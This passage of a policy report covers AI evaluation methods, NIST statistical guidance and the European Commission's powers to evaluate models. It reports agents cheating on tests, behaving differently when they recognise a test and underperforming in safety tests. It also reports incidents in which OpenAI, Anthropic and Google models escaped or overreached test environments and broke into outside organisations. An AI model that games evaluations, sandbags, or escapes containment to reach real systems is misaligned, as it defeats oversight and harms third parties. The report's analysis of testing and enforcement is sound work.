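For the third exercise, in July 2025, the network turned to agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore tested two agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The tests used 156 tasks in each of nine languages, adding Hindi and dropping Cantonese and Malay. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. Others were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or with an ambiguity that could lead the agent to send data to the wrong person.

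The larger agent passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages, and the smaller one averaged 23%. These figures measure more than safety, because an agent also failed if it could not complete a harmless request. In English, this happened on about 30% of the harmless tasks. An agent could therefore improve its score by using its tools better, without becoming more cautious.

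An agent can also appear safe because it is less capable. The Canadian team found that the smaller agent did better on sensitive information in Farsi than in English, apparently because it was worse at carrying out malicious instructions in Farsi. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. France recommended a separate pass rate for each type of task, which would make this problem easier to see.

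The larger agent passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi, with one run in each language. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the 9.7-point difference would be about 5.6 points, so chance could explain the difference. Comparing the results task by task would be more precise, because the tasks were the same in both languages.

Two automated judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. Agents' actions are harder to judge than chat responses, but a change in procedure may also have contributed to the disagreement. Reviewers could see the judge's verdict in the February exercise, but in July the organisers kept the verdicts off the main review sheet, so reviewers may have been less inclined to agree with them.

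In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models, E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles, varying one setting at a time. The choice of puzzle set made the biggest difference. With the standard settings, E succeeded in about 68% of attempts on one set and 11% on the other. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely improved results, even though E had reached the lower limit in about 81% of failures on the harder set.

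Faults in the test environment caused some of the failures. The instructions for one puzzle referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of model F's failures and 13% of model E's on the easier set. A better model might have worked around many of them, so deleting every affected attempt would also distort the score.

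The published report's detailed analysis shows that E got worse when the evaluators made its output more random, but its list of key findings mistakenly attributes this to F. The UK AI Security Institute's summary repeats the mistake. Readers can catch it only because Seah and colleagues published the underlying results.

Joint testing doesn't necessarily enable every member to test independently. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In the third exercise, Kenya wrote fraud tasks and translated material into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. Adan and colleagues argue that independent evaluators need the means to run and repeat tests, as well as freedom over methods and publication. This standard is reasonable, but open-weight models alone would not meet it,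 since Kenya would still need the computers to run them.

Singapore and South Korea later examined accidental leaks more closely. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) covers 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, in which an agent might reveal a password or send internal information to an outsider.

### Eight practices and five open questions

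In February 2026, the network published eight practices on which its members agreed. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out:

- Decide what the evaluation is for before designing it.
- Explain the methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- Choose settings that match the question, whether that is a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
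- Check the quality of the test and its results, for example by reading transcripts.
- Describe each evaluation separately.
- Make the headline findings understandable to non-specialists.
- Include uncertainty estimates and realistic test conditions, so that the results are more likely to hold elsewhere.
- Consider performance, reliability and safeguards in different languages and cultures.

Few evaluators would object to any of these practices, partly because they leave the hard choices open. In the 2024 reading test, for example, both the refined American instructions and the basic British ones could have been suitable, depending on the question. The advice about headlines is harder to follow than it looks. A minister can easily understand "The agent scored 70%" but learns little from it. "The agent booked the right flight in seven of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere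 from about 40% to 89%" is nearly as simple and much harder to misuse.

The members also published five questions they had not settled. Several institutes have since proposed answers, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises them. Canada's institute wrote one of these answers, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, for the website of ISED, the country's industry ministry.

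| Open question | Members' later proposals |
| --- | --- |
| Should every evaluation start from a theory of how a capability could cause harm? | No agreed answer; some benchmark tests do not measure risk |
| What should evaluators prioritise? | France: identify the decision the test will inform, start with cheap tests and go deeper if they find something |
| What should evaluators share? | Canada: as much as possible, except details that enable misuse or spoil the test |
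| How flexible should report templates be? | Canada: flexible enough for different tests, because rigid templates can encourage gaming |
| How should evaluators test whole systems? | Singapore: build realistic environments, and measure how a system reaches a result as well as the result |

The network's more detailed guidance followed in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes it as support for outside organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. The guidance omits several harder subjects, including safeguards and most problems specific to agents. Agents are a priority for the network's next guidance.

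### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks that was open for comment until 31 March 2026. The draft covers setting an evaluation's objectives, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff, but also expects it to help people who use evaluations when buying AI systems.

NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, covers the statistics of AI benchmark evaluations. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* says NIST wanted to correct reports that rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different measures of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty. For example, a report might confuse benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, with generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider class of similar questions.

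An example shows why they need different margins of error. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, drawn at random from a much larger collection. A model has a 90% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly and a 50% chance on each of the other 50. Its benchmark accuracy is 70%, but the evaluator has to estimate this from the model's answers.

Let n be the number of questions and k the number of attempts at each. Let A be the average of p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer to a question, and V the variance of p between questions. Here A is 0.17 and V is 0.04. If attempts are independent, the standard errors are approximately

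benchmark accuracy: √(A / nk)

generalized accuracy: √(V / n + A / nk).

| Questions | Attempts at each | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 4.1 points | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.3 points | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 100 | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |

With 100 questions, the standard error of generalized accuracy never falls below 2.0 points, however many times the evaluator asks each one. For a total of 1,000 answers, asking 1,000 different questions once each gives a standard error of about 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 points for asking 100 questions ten times each.

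NIST uses a more elaborate method, generalized linear mixed models, which can separate these sources of variation and estimate each question's difficulty. CAISI's aggregate capability score also relies on difficulty estimates, but for a different purpose.

ISED gives a simpler example, in which a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval for its accuracy on similar questions is 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better. That conclusion is right, but overlapping intervals are only a rough guide. If the rival got the same 83 questions right and six more, the intervals would still overlap. Yet if the models were equally good, all six differences would favour the same model only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5^6). Readers can make this comparison only if the evaluator publishes results for each question.

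### Measuring help to people

A benchmark usually measures what a model does alone, while an uplift study measures how much the model helps people, by comparing those who use it with those who use only, say, an internet search. The two results can differ widely because people may ask the model the wrong questions or fail to spot a bad answer. For example, if a model answers 80% of questions correctly, but people complete a related task 45% of the time with it and 30% without it, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

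The network's guidance leaves out studies that measure how much AI helps people perform tasks, such as UK AISI's study of non-experts writing laboratory procedures. NIST covered this kind of measurement in SP 2400-801, a draft from late 2026.

### When the model undermines the test

A model can score well without having the ability the evaluator wants to measure. For example, an agent may look up answers, disable checks or find a solution file left in the test environment. The International Network advises evaluators to cut off internet access unless the task requires it, isolate the environment and use software to search transcripts for cheating.

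The software is useful because cheating can be rare enough for people to miss. If an agent cheats in 2% of runs and a reviewer reads 50 random transcripts, the chance of finding no cheating is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Rare cheating may hardly change an average score, but it matters a lot if the only recorded success on a dangerous task turns out to be fake. The software also makes mistakes, so the network recommends checking a sample of its findings against human judgements.

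Some agents behave differently because they notice that the situation is artificial. In the 2025 fraud tests, one agent invented an identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while describing the task as an exercise. The evaluators counted this as unsafe, although the transcript doesn't show whether the agent would have refused a request it thought was real. The evaluators found at least seven signs of such awareness in the English tests alone, and a model may also recognise a test without showing any sign of it.

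Models may also underperform when they recognise or object to a test. The latest *International AI Safety Report* cites evidence of models underperforming in safety tests, according to the newsletter AI Evaluation (2026).

### The contents of a complete public report

ISED's paper and the network's guidance together provide most of a checklist. The joint tests show why many of the items matter.

| What the report should contain | Error that an omission allows |
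| --- | --- |
| Purpose and intended setting | A reader treats a hacking score as evidence of good office work |
| Model version, host and safeguards | A customer expects the public model to behave like a special test version |
| Number, source, date and language of the tasks | A reader overlooks contamination or a narrow set of tasks |
| Instructions, tools and limits | A difference between laboratories looks like a difference between models |
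| Number of attempts and how the evaluator combined them | One success in ten attempts looks like dependable performance |
| Scoring method and human checks | A lenient automated judge hides half of the unacceptable responses |
| Uncertainty, with the type of margin and accuracy | Chance looks like progress, or a precise score on old questions looks like a precise forecast |
| Results by task type and language | A good average hides a weak safeguard in Japanese |
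| A human or other baseline | Nobody can tell whether 10% is a strong or a poor score |
| Faulty tasks, cheating and exclusions | Broken tasks make a model look worse, or stolen answers make it look better |
| Signs that the model recognised the test | Readers assume it will behave the same way in real use |
| Funding, conflicts of interest and the developer's role | Readers mistake a result that the developer influenced for an independent one |
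| Main limits, in plain language next to the headline | Officials repeat the score without the conditions attached to it |

Public evaluators do not always meet this standard. UK AISI's trends report withheld the models' names, and the joint findings on Kimi K3 did not identify the American models in the comparison. The network also anonymised the models in its 2025 agent tests. That is easier to defend because the network aimed to improve methods, but it means nobody can use the pass rates to choose an agent.

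CAISI has published a template for evaluation reports. In August 2026, NIST also invited comments on another draft, NIST AI 200-2, including from procurement specialists and other users of evaluation reports. These users may notice different gaps than technical staff do.

ISED recommends withholding from the public dangerous information, successful attack methods and enough of the test questions to limit contamination. Developers may need the details of an attack to fix a model, and trusted governments may need them to judge the risk. Evaluators can still publish how many questions there were, who wrote them and how they checked the answers.

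## The European Union's power to evaluate general-purpose AI models

Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, the European Commission has been able to compel access to models since 2 August 2026. By early December, it had publicly confirmed using only one of its new enforcement powers, the power to request information.

### From a request for information to a fine

The EU AI Act separates what developers must do from what the Commission may do. Article 55 sets duties for providers, the companies that put models on the market, if their models pose systemic risk. They have to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the computers it runs on. The Commission's power to run its own evaluation is in Article 92. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes that power as part of an escalating sequence backed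 by fines:

| Article | Power | When the Commission can use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 91 | Require documents and information | To assess whether a provider is complying |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and require access to it | When the information is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risk |
| 93 | Require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When a provider is not complying, or an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk |
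| 101 | Fine the provider | When a provider intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information or refuses access |

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the AI Office's first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough. The AI Office had been holding these dialogues for a year before the formal powers took effect.

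*Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, lets the AI Office evaluate any general-purpose model if the information it requested is insufficient to judge compliance. If the model poses systemic risk, the AI Office can also investigate that risk without first finding the information insufficient. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the Board's approval.

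The scientific panel's 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert may lead to an investigation of systemic risk, but the experts cannot order an evaluation, and the AI Office can start one without them. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced their appointment in June. They serve two-year terms.

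The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with a provider about the provider's internal tests and safeguards before asking for access. This step is optional, so a provider cannot delay an evaluation by insisting on it. The request for access must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusing.

If the evaluation finds a serious problem, Article 93 lets the Commission require the provider to reduce the risk or, in an extreme case, take the model off the market. The provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding before closing the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, where companies promise to change their conduct and avoid a formal finding against them.

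The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Article 101 also applies the 3% ceiling to companies that withhold information or access, so the lower ceiling Christoph gives for them, 1% or €7.5 million, appears to be a mistake. With that lower ceiling, a company expecting a damaging evaluation might have found it cheaper to refuse access.

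### Access to the model and the choice of experts

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the detailed rules. It took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the European Commission's powers began. The access the Commission requests must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It may include the model's weights, its source code, the servers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can extend to everything the provider's own employees can access.

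Evaluators elsewhere have often had less access to models. UK AISI, for example, often could not fine-tune the models in its trends report. With a model's weights, the Commission's testers could train it further, remove its built-in safeguards, or test it without sending their questions to the provider.

The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the connection. Speed matters because one attempt on the simulated company that UK AISI and CAISI used to evaluate Kimi K3 could consume 100 million tokens, which would take about 28 hours at 1,000 tokens a second.

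The Commission can make the provider switch off any logging of the testers' work when the evaluation's integrity or confidentiality requires it. CAISI had no such protection when it sent private test questions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers. A provider that keeps a record of the questions could train on them or adjust the model while the test is still running. Without logs, however, the provider has no record of its own to check the Commission's account against.

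The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, hire them under a procurement contract, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. To judge an expert's independence, it has to consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources; earlier evaluations for the Commission; and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

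The Commission may appoint an expert who recently worked for the provider, such as a testing firm that finished a job for it eight months ago, but it must take that work into account. This flexibility is probably necessary because the people who know how to test the strongest models have often learned by working for the companies that build them. Providers can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if there is serious doubt about the expert's independence.

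The rules are less clear about experts with a stake in the outcome. A panel member who supported an alert about a model could later test that model for the Commission. The regulation focuses on ties to companies, so a provider might have trouble citing it to object that the expert has already taken a side.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and evidence that at first sight points to an infringement. The measures can include keeping a model off the market, a power that British MPs found the UK lacks. A provider might challenge interim measures in court, because the two articles on which the regulation is based authorise arrangements for evaluations and fines but do not mention such measures.

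### What a test score can prove

The AI Act sets no maximum hacking score or minimum accuracy score for general-purpose models. An evaluation result becomes legal evidence only when it is relevant to one of the provider's duties.

A provider must find out what its model can do, assess the risk and reduce it, but having a dangerous capability is not itself an infringement. Suppose the Commission finds that a model answers 80% of difficult questions about dangerous viruses. If the provider had already documented this ability and added adequate safeguards, the result would mostly confirm the provider's report. A provider that never tested its model properly could break the law even if the model turned out to be harmless.

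Poor reliability is not in itself an infringement of the AI Act. Under Article 55, reliability matters mainly for safeguards, because an attacker can keep trying until one fails.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which most of the relevant providers have signed, calls for signatories to define in advance which levels of systemic risk they will accept. This gives the Commission another standard, because a tester can compare a result with the company's own limit. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent company that had not signed. Non-signatories can expect more requests for information.

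To fine a company, the Commission also has to show intent or negligence. A company that missed a danger despite using the best available test is therefore in a much better position than one that chose an easy test.

### A hypothetical case

A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion sells a model in the EU. The company states in its safety report that the model cannot take over a small corporate network by itself, citing as evidence that the model failed all 20 attempts in a simulation. Outside researchers then see the model do something similar, and the scientific panel sends an alert.

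The AI Office asks for the company's logs under Article 91. They reveal that the company stopped every attempt after 5 million tokens, which leaves open what the model could do with more. The AI Office consults the Board and requires access to the model both with and without its safeguards. Its experts run 40 attempts on each version, with a limit of 100 million tokens. The invented results, with Wilson intervals, are:

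| Test | Successful attempts | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company, safeguards off, 5 million tokens | 0 of 20 | 0–16% |
| Experts, safeguards off, 100 million tokens | 14 of 40 | 22–50% |
| Experts, safeguards on, 100 million tokens | 1 of 40 | 0.4–13% |

The 14 successes show that the model has the capability. They do not by themselves establish an infringement, but they might justify demanding stronger protections under Article 93.

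The company's own test is more damaging. Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and a limit of 5 million tokens may have been too low to meet that standard. Even if the limit was reasonable, 20 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 16%, so the company should not have written that the model "cannot" do the task. If the logs show that the model was still making progress when the company stopped it, negligence would be easier to prove.

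The experts succeeded only once with the safeguards on, which helps the company because it suggests that the public version is much less dangerous. This result would help less if the company stored the model's weights carelessly, because a thief could run the model without the safeguards. The experts' attempts do not measure the risk of theft, so the Commission would need separate evidence about security.

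If the company's reply under Article 91 had concealed the token limit, the Commission could also fine it for supplying misleading information, regardless of the model's score.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Under the European Commission's regulation, the reply can run to 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, and annexes of evidence do not count towards the limit. The company could argue that:

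- an expert had a contract with a rival;
- the experts tested an outdated version of the model;
- the simulation had no active defenders, so it exaggerated the danger to real companies;
- 5 million tokens was a normal limit when the company ran its test.

The argument about the normal limit may be the strongest, because it directly addresses whether the company met the state of the art. The company would find it harder to attribute the result to chance. If the two tests without safeguards had the same underlying success rate, all 14 successes would fall in the experts' 40 attempts only about 0.1% of the time. The company therefore has to dispute the settings or what the result means.

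To do that, the company's engineers would want to read the transcripts. The company is entitled to every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with other parties' secrets removed. Normally its outside lawyers and technical experts can also read the full file under strict confidentiality terms. Neither the company nor these advisers have a right to see internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. If the Commission had switched off the company's logging, the Commission's transcripts would be the only complete record of the test, and a fair hearing would depend on the file including them.

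The case could end with a binding commitment to repeat the tests with higher limits, or with a fine of up to €600 million. The company could ask the EU's courts to review a fine. The Commission would have little reason to hurry, since it has five years from the infringement to impose one. Each formal request for information or access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court.

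### What the Commission can publish

Neither Article 92 nor the European Commission's regulation requires the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation. A company building a product on a model might therefore never learn that the Commission had tested the model, or how it performed.

The regulation prohibits the Commission from disclosing business secrets and other confidential information obtained for its proceedings. The Commission can override a claim of confidentiality if the information is not secret or if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, but it must first give the company at least a week to object. Outside experts must also keep what they learn confidential. A provider that receives documents from the Commission's file can use them only in that case and related ones, so it cannot publish a rival's secrets.

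These rules allow a useful public report. In the hypothetical case, the Commission could probably publish the 14 successes in 40 attempts, the token limit and the confidence interval without revealing anything about how the model works. The regulation also lets companies mark the secrets in a Commission decision, which suggests that outsiders may eventually see redacted decisions. Christoph notes that the Commission published preliminary findings when enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

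Members of the public can request documents under the EU's general transparency law. That law has exceptions for investigations and commercial interests, so a request during an open case would probably fail.

### ENISA's access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing two of the most capable American models in September. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), an AFP report of 10 September, quotes a Commission spokesman confirming that ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agency had already received access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

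ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, obtained Mythos through negotiation, and nothing made public suggests that the Commission used Article 92. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), Anthropic decided to let the agency join Project Glasswing, the company's programme for giving selected organisations early access. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* presents the testing as an early example of regulators examining models under Article 55, but that article sets duties for providers.

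Anthropic also appears to have set the terms of access. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use the model only for defence and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1. In an Article 92 evaluation, the Commission would set the conditions, and the provider could not impose limits that materially impede the test. A restriction to defensive use might do so if the Commission were testing how well the model can carry out attacks.

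ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. It got access to Anthropic's Mythos more than three months after the agreement in principle. American export controls on Mythos 5 account for less than three weeks of that delay, and Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reports that the parties spent months arguing over the nature and scope of the access. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier given ENISA another model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

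IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports a Commission spokesman as saying that the Commission would make sure to get access to Anthropic's Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August. The prospect of being compelled to give access may have influenced Anthropic, but the Commission has not said whether it did.

Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, so any ENISA score would be hard to compare with those from UK AISI or CAISI. The AI Office could still use ENISA's findings as a reason to ask a provider for documents or start its own evaluation.

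### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first formal step was to send requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported in late August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible investigation.

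According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays reporting by Euractiv, the requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright, so that number overstates the scrutiny of safety. Selected developers of the most advanced models received separate requests about how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they follow those evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

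Two incidents that became public in July had made some of these questions urgent. In one, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models, trying to cheat on their evaluation, exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. Anthropic disclosed the other incident, in which its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

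Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in October that the first requests to providers of the most advanced models covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

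On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By that account, it had not yet demanded access to either company's models under Article 92.

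The Commission can evaluate a model without first opening proceedings, though opening them would signal that a fine is possible. Its record under the Digital Services Act suggests that a penalty would take time. Christoph notes that the Commission opened a case against X within months of that law's duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

### Whether the Act covers incidents during internal testing

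The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers who spoke to reporters in October argued that the two incidents are therefore outside the Commission's authority, because both happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

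According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's preparations told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The wording of Article 55 partly supports this interpretation, since it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. If the exemption covered everything before release, the reference to development would have little effect.

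The answer may depend on the model. OpenAI widely released Sol, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, on 9 July, before confirming the breach. If the test took place after that date, OpenAI could hardly describe it as testing before release, at least for Sol. A prototype that OpenAI had never sold would be a harder case for the Commission.

The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This exception seems designed for trials that a developer plans, such as using a system in a hospital for a month. A court might not accept that a laboratory test becomes such a trial when an agent accidentally escapes and breaks into a real company.

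The location of the tests is a weaker defence. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) notes that the Act can apply to people outside the EU, including in the United States, and that its exceptions do not cover all research. The Commission has also asked whether the breaches affected organisations based in the EU. If they did, it would be easier to argue that the risk was European.

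The Commission's safest route would probably be to treat the incidents as evidence about models already on the market. It would then not have to claim that the hacking itself broke the AI Act. It could argue that a company whose agents escaped from its tests had underestimated what its released models can do, or had failed to reduce a risk it knew about.

The companies might also object to a fine for conduct before 2 August 2026. The duties for providers have applied since August 2025, but the power to impose fines began only then, after both incidents had become public. The objection would be weaker if a company's assessment or security was still inadequate after the power to fine began.

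Similar cases are likely to come up whatever happens to these two. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model had guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the exercise.

### Staff, contractors and national authorities

The AI Office has few people for this work. Before the powers took effect, it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's members had technical backgrounds. Stan put the unit's size at 36 in late July. The organisation Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the unit's size.

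Besides technical experts, the AI Office needs people for each evaluation to write the access decision, protect the model's weights, answer the provider's objections and prepare the file for a possible court case. A unit of 40 people could evaluate a few models a year, but it would struggle to test every major release from every large developer.

Outside experts can add capacity, although Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the strongest models. The scientific panel's 60 members help, but they also have to advise the AI Office and national authorities. In July, the European Commission announced a call to establish an EU evaluation capacity, including for cybersecurity, to support the AI Office. It expects the new capacity to be operational in 2027. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, are also building a secure platform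 for testing AI in cybersecurity. Techzine says the platform should be ready by the end of 2026.

Until then, the AI Office will probably rely heavily on reading companies' own tests. This can reveal an obvious flaw in a report, such as the low token limit in the hypothetical case, but it is a poor way to find a dangerous ability that the company never looked for.

Member states can also help, and France's INESIA lists support for regulation among its missions. But national authorities have their own enforcement work. The Commission's statement, reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, splits enforcement of the transparency rules and the bans on certain practices between them and the AI Office. The AI Office covers systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines.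 National authorities cover most other systems, such as a bank's chatbot that runs on another company's model.

The statement acknowledges that enforcement depends on member states giving these authorities enough resources. If a bank's chatbot fails because of a fault in the underlying model, an understaffed national authority may not trace the fault or tell the AI Office about it. But the bank can complain about the model's provider directly to the AI Office, a right the AI Act gives to companies that build on general-purpose models.

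## Testing high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies software that scores bank customers' creditworthiness as high-risk, but usually not a bank's chatbot. Unlike general-purpose models, high-risk systems must be accurate enough for their purpose. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this requirement to December 2027 at the earliest, so no authority has enforced it yet.

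An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or the product that contains it. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit and policing. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices. AI that serves as a safety component of a product covered by those laws is generally high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment. Small differences in use can change a system's classification. For example, the European Commission says that software that identifies people remotely is high-risk, but software that confirms people are who they claim to be is not. NIST tests face recognition for both purposes.

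### What Articles 8 to 15 require

Article 8 tells providers to meet the requirements in the seven articles that follow it. The original text of the Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), gives a tester something to work with in each of them:

| Article | What the provider must do | How a tester can use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | Manage risks, and test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Compare results with the provider's own threshold |
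| 10 | Use suitable, sufficiently representative data | Check whether the data resemble the people the system will judge |
| 11 | Write technical documentation | Read the provider's test reports |
| 12 | Make the system keep logs | Reconstruct a disputed decision |
| 13 | Supply instructions for use | Find the declared accuracy and known limits |
| 14 | Make human oversight possible | Check whether people catch the system's mistakes |
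| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Measure them |

*Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. The provider must declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

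The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example by having a backup. If it keeps learning after release, the provider must guard against feedback loops. A fraud detector that sends most inspectors to one district will find more fraud there, which may teach it to send even more. Deliberate attacks, such as planting false examples in the training data, come under cybersecurity in the Act, although many evaluators treat resistance to attack as part of robustness.

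The word "consistently" is the closest Article 15 comes to requiring reliability. It clearly covers a system that gets worse over the years, and less clearly a loan program that approves an application in the morning and rejects the same one in the afternoon, since the program's average accuracy could be the same every day.

Article 15 also requires the Commission to work with metrology (measurement science) and benchmarking authorities to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. France's LNE is one metrology laboratory that could contribute. The duty is weak because it has no deadline and the Commission could fulfil it without anyone producing a usable method.

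### Who tests a system before its sale

The provider does most of the testing. It must carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. It must keep the documentation for ten years. A substantial change to the system may require a new assessment.

For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system. The European Parliament and Council note that biometric systems are currently the only systems in that annex whose assessment can involve a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. A company can therefore start selling a hiring program that nobody else has tested.

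A notified body examines the provider's documentation and can ask for more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it carries out its own. The provider pays for this work, which gives the notified body a commercial reason to be lenient. The Act's independence rules are meant to counter this incentive.

AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment that the product's own law requires, which must also cover Articles 8 to 15. Some product laws let manufacturers skip the notified body if they follow harmonised standards. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. For a high-risk system, a manufacturer can skip the notified body only if it has also followed harmonised standards, or common specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all of Articles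 8 to 15.

The Omnibus also makes the AI Office responsible for any outside assessment that a system under its supervision needs before sale. The Office must delegate the work to a notified body, again at the provider's expense.

### How an authority investigates

After a system goes on sale, national market surveillance authorities check it. *Article 74*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, divides the work by sector. Normally, a financial supervisor checks a bank's credit scoring and a medical device authority checks AI in a scanner. A data protection authority usually checks biometric systems for the police.

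The authority can start by reviewing the provider's documentation and the training, validation and test data, to which Article 74 gives it full access as far as its task requires. It can then measure contamination directly by searching for cases that appear in both the training and test data, which CAISI cannot do for a closed American model.

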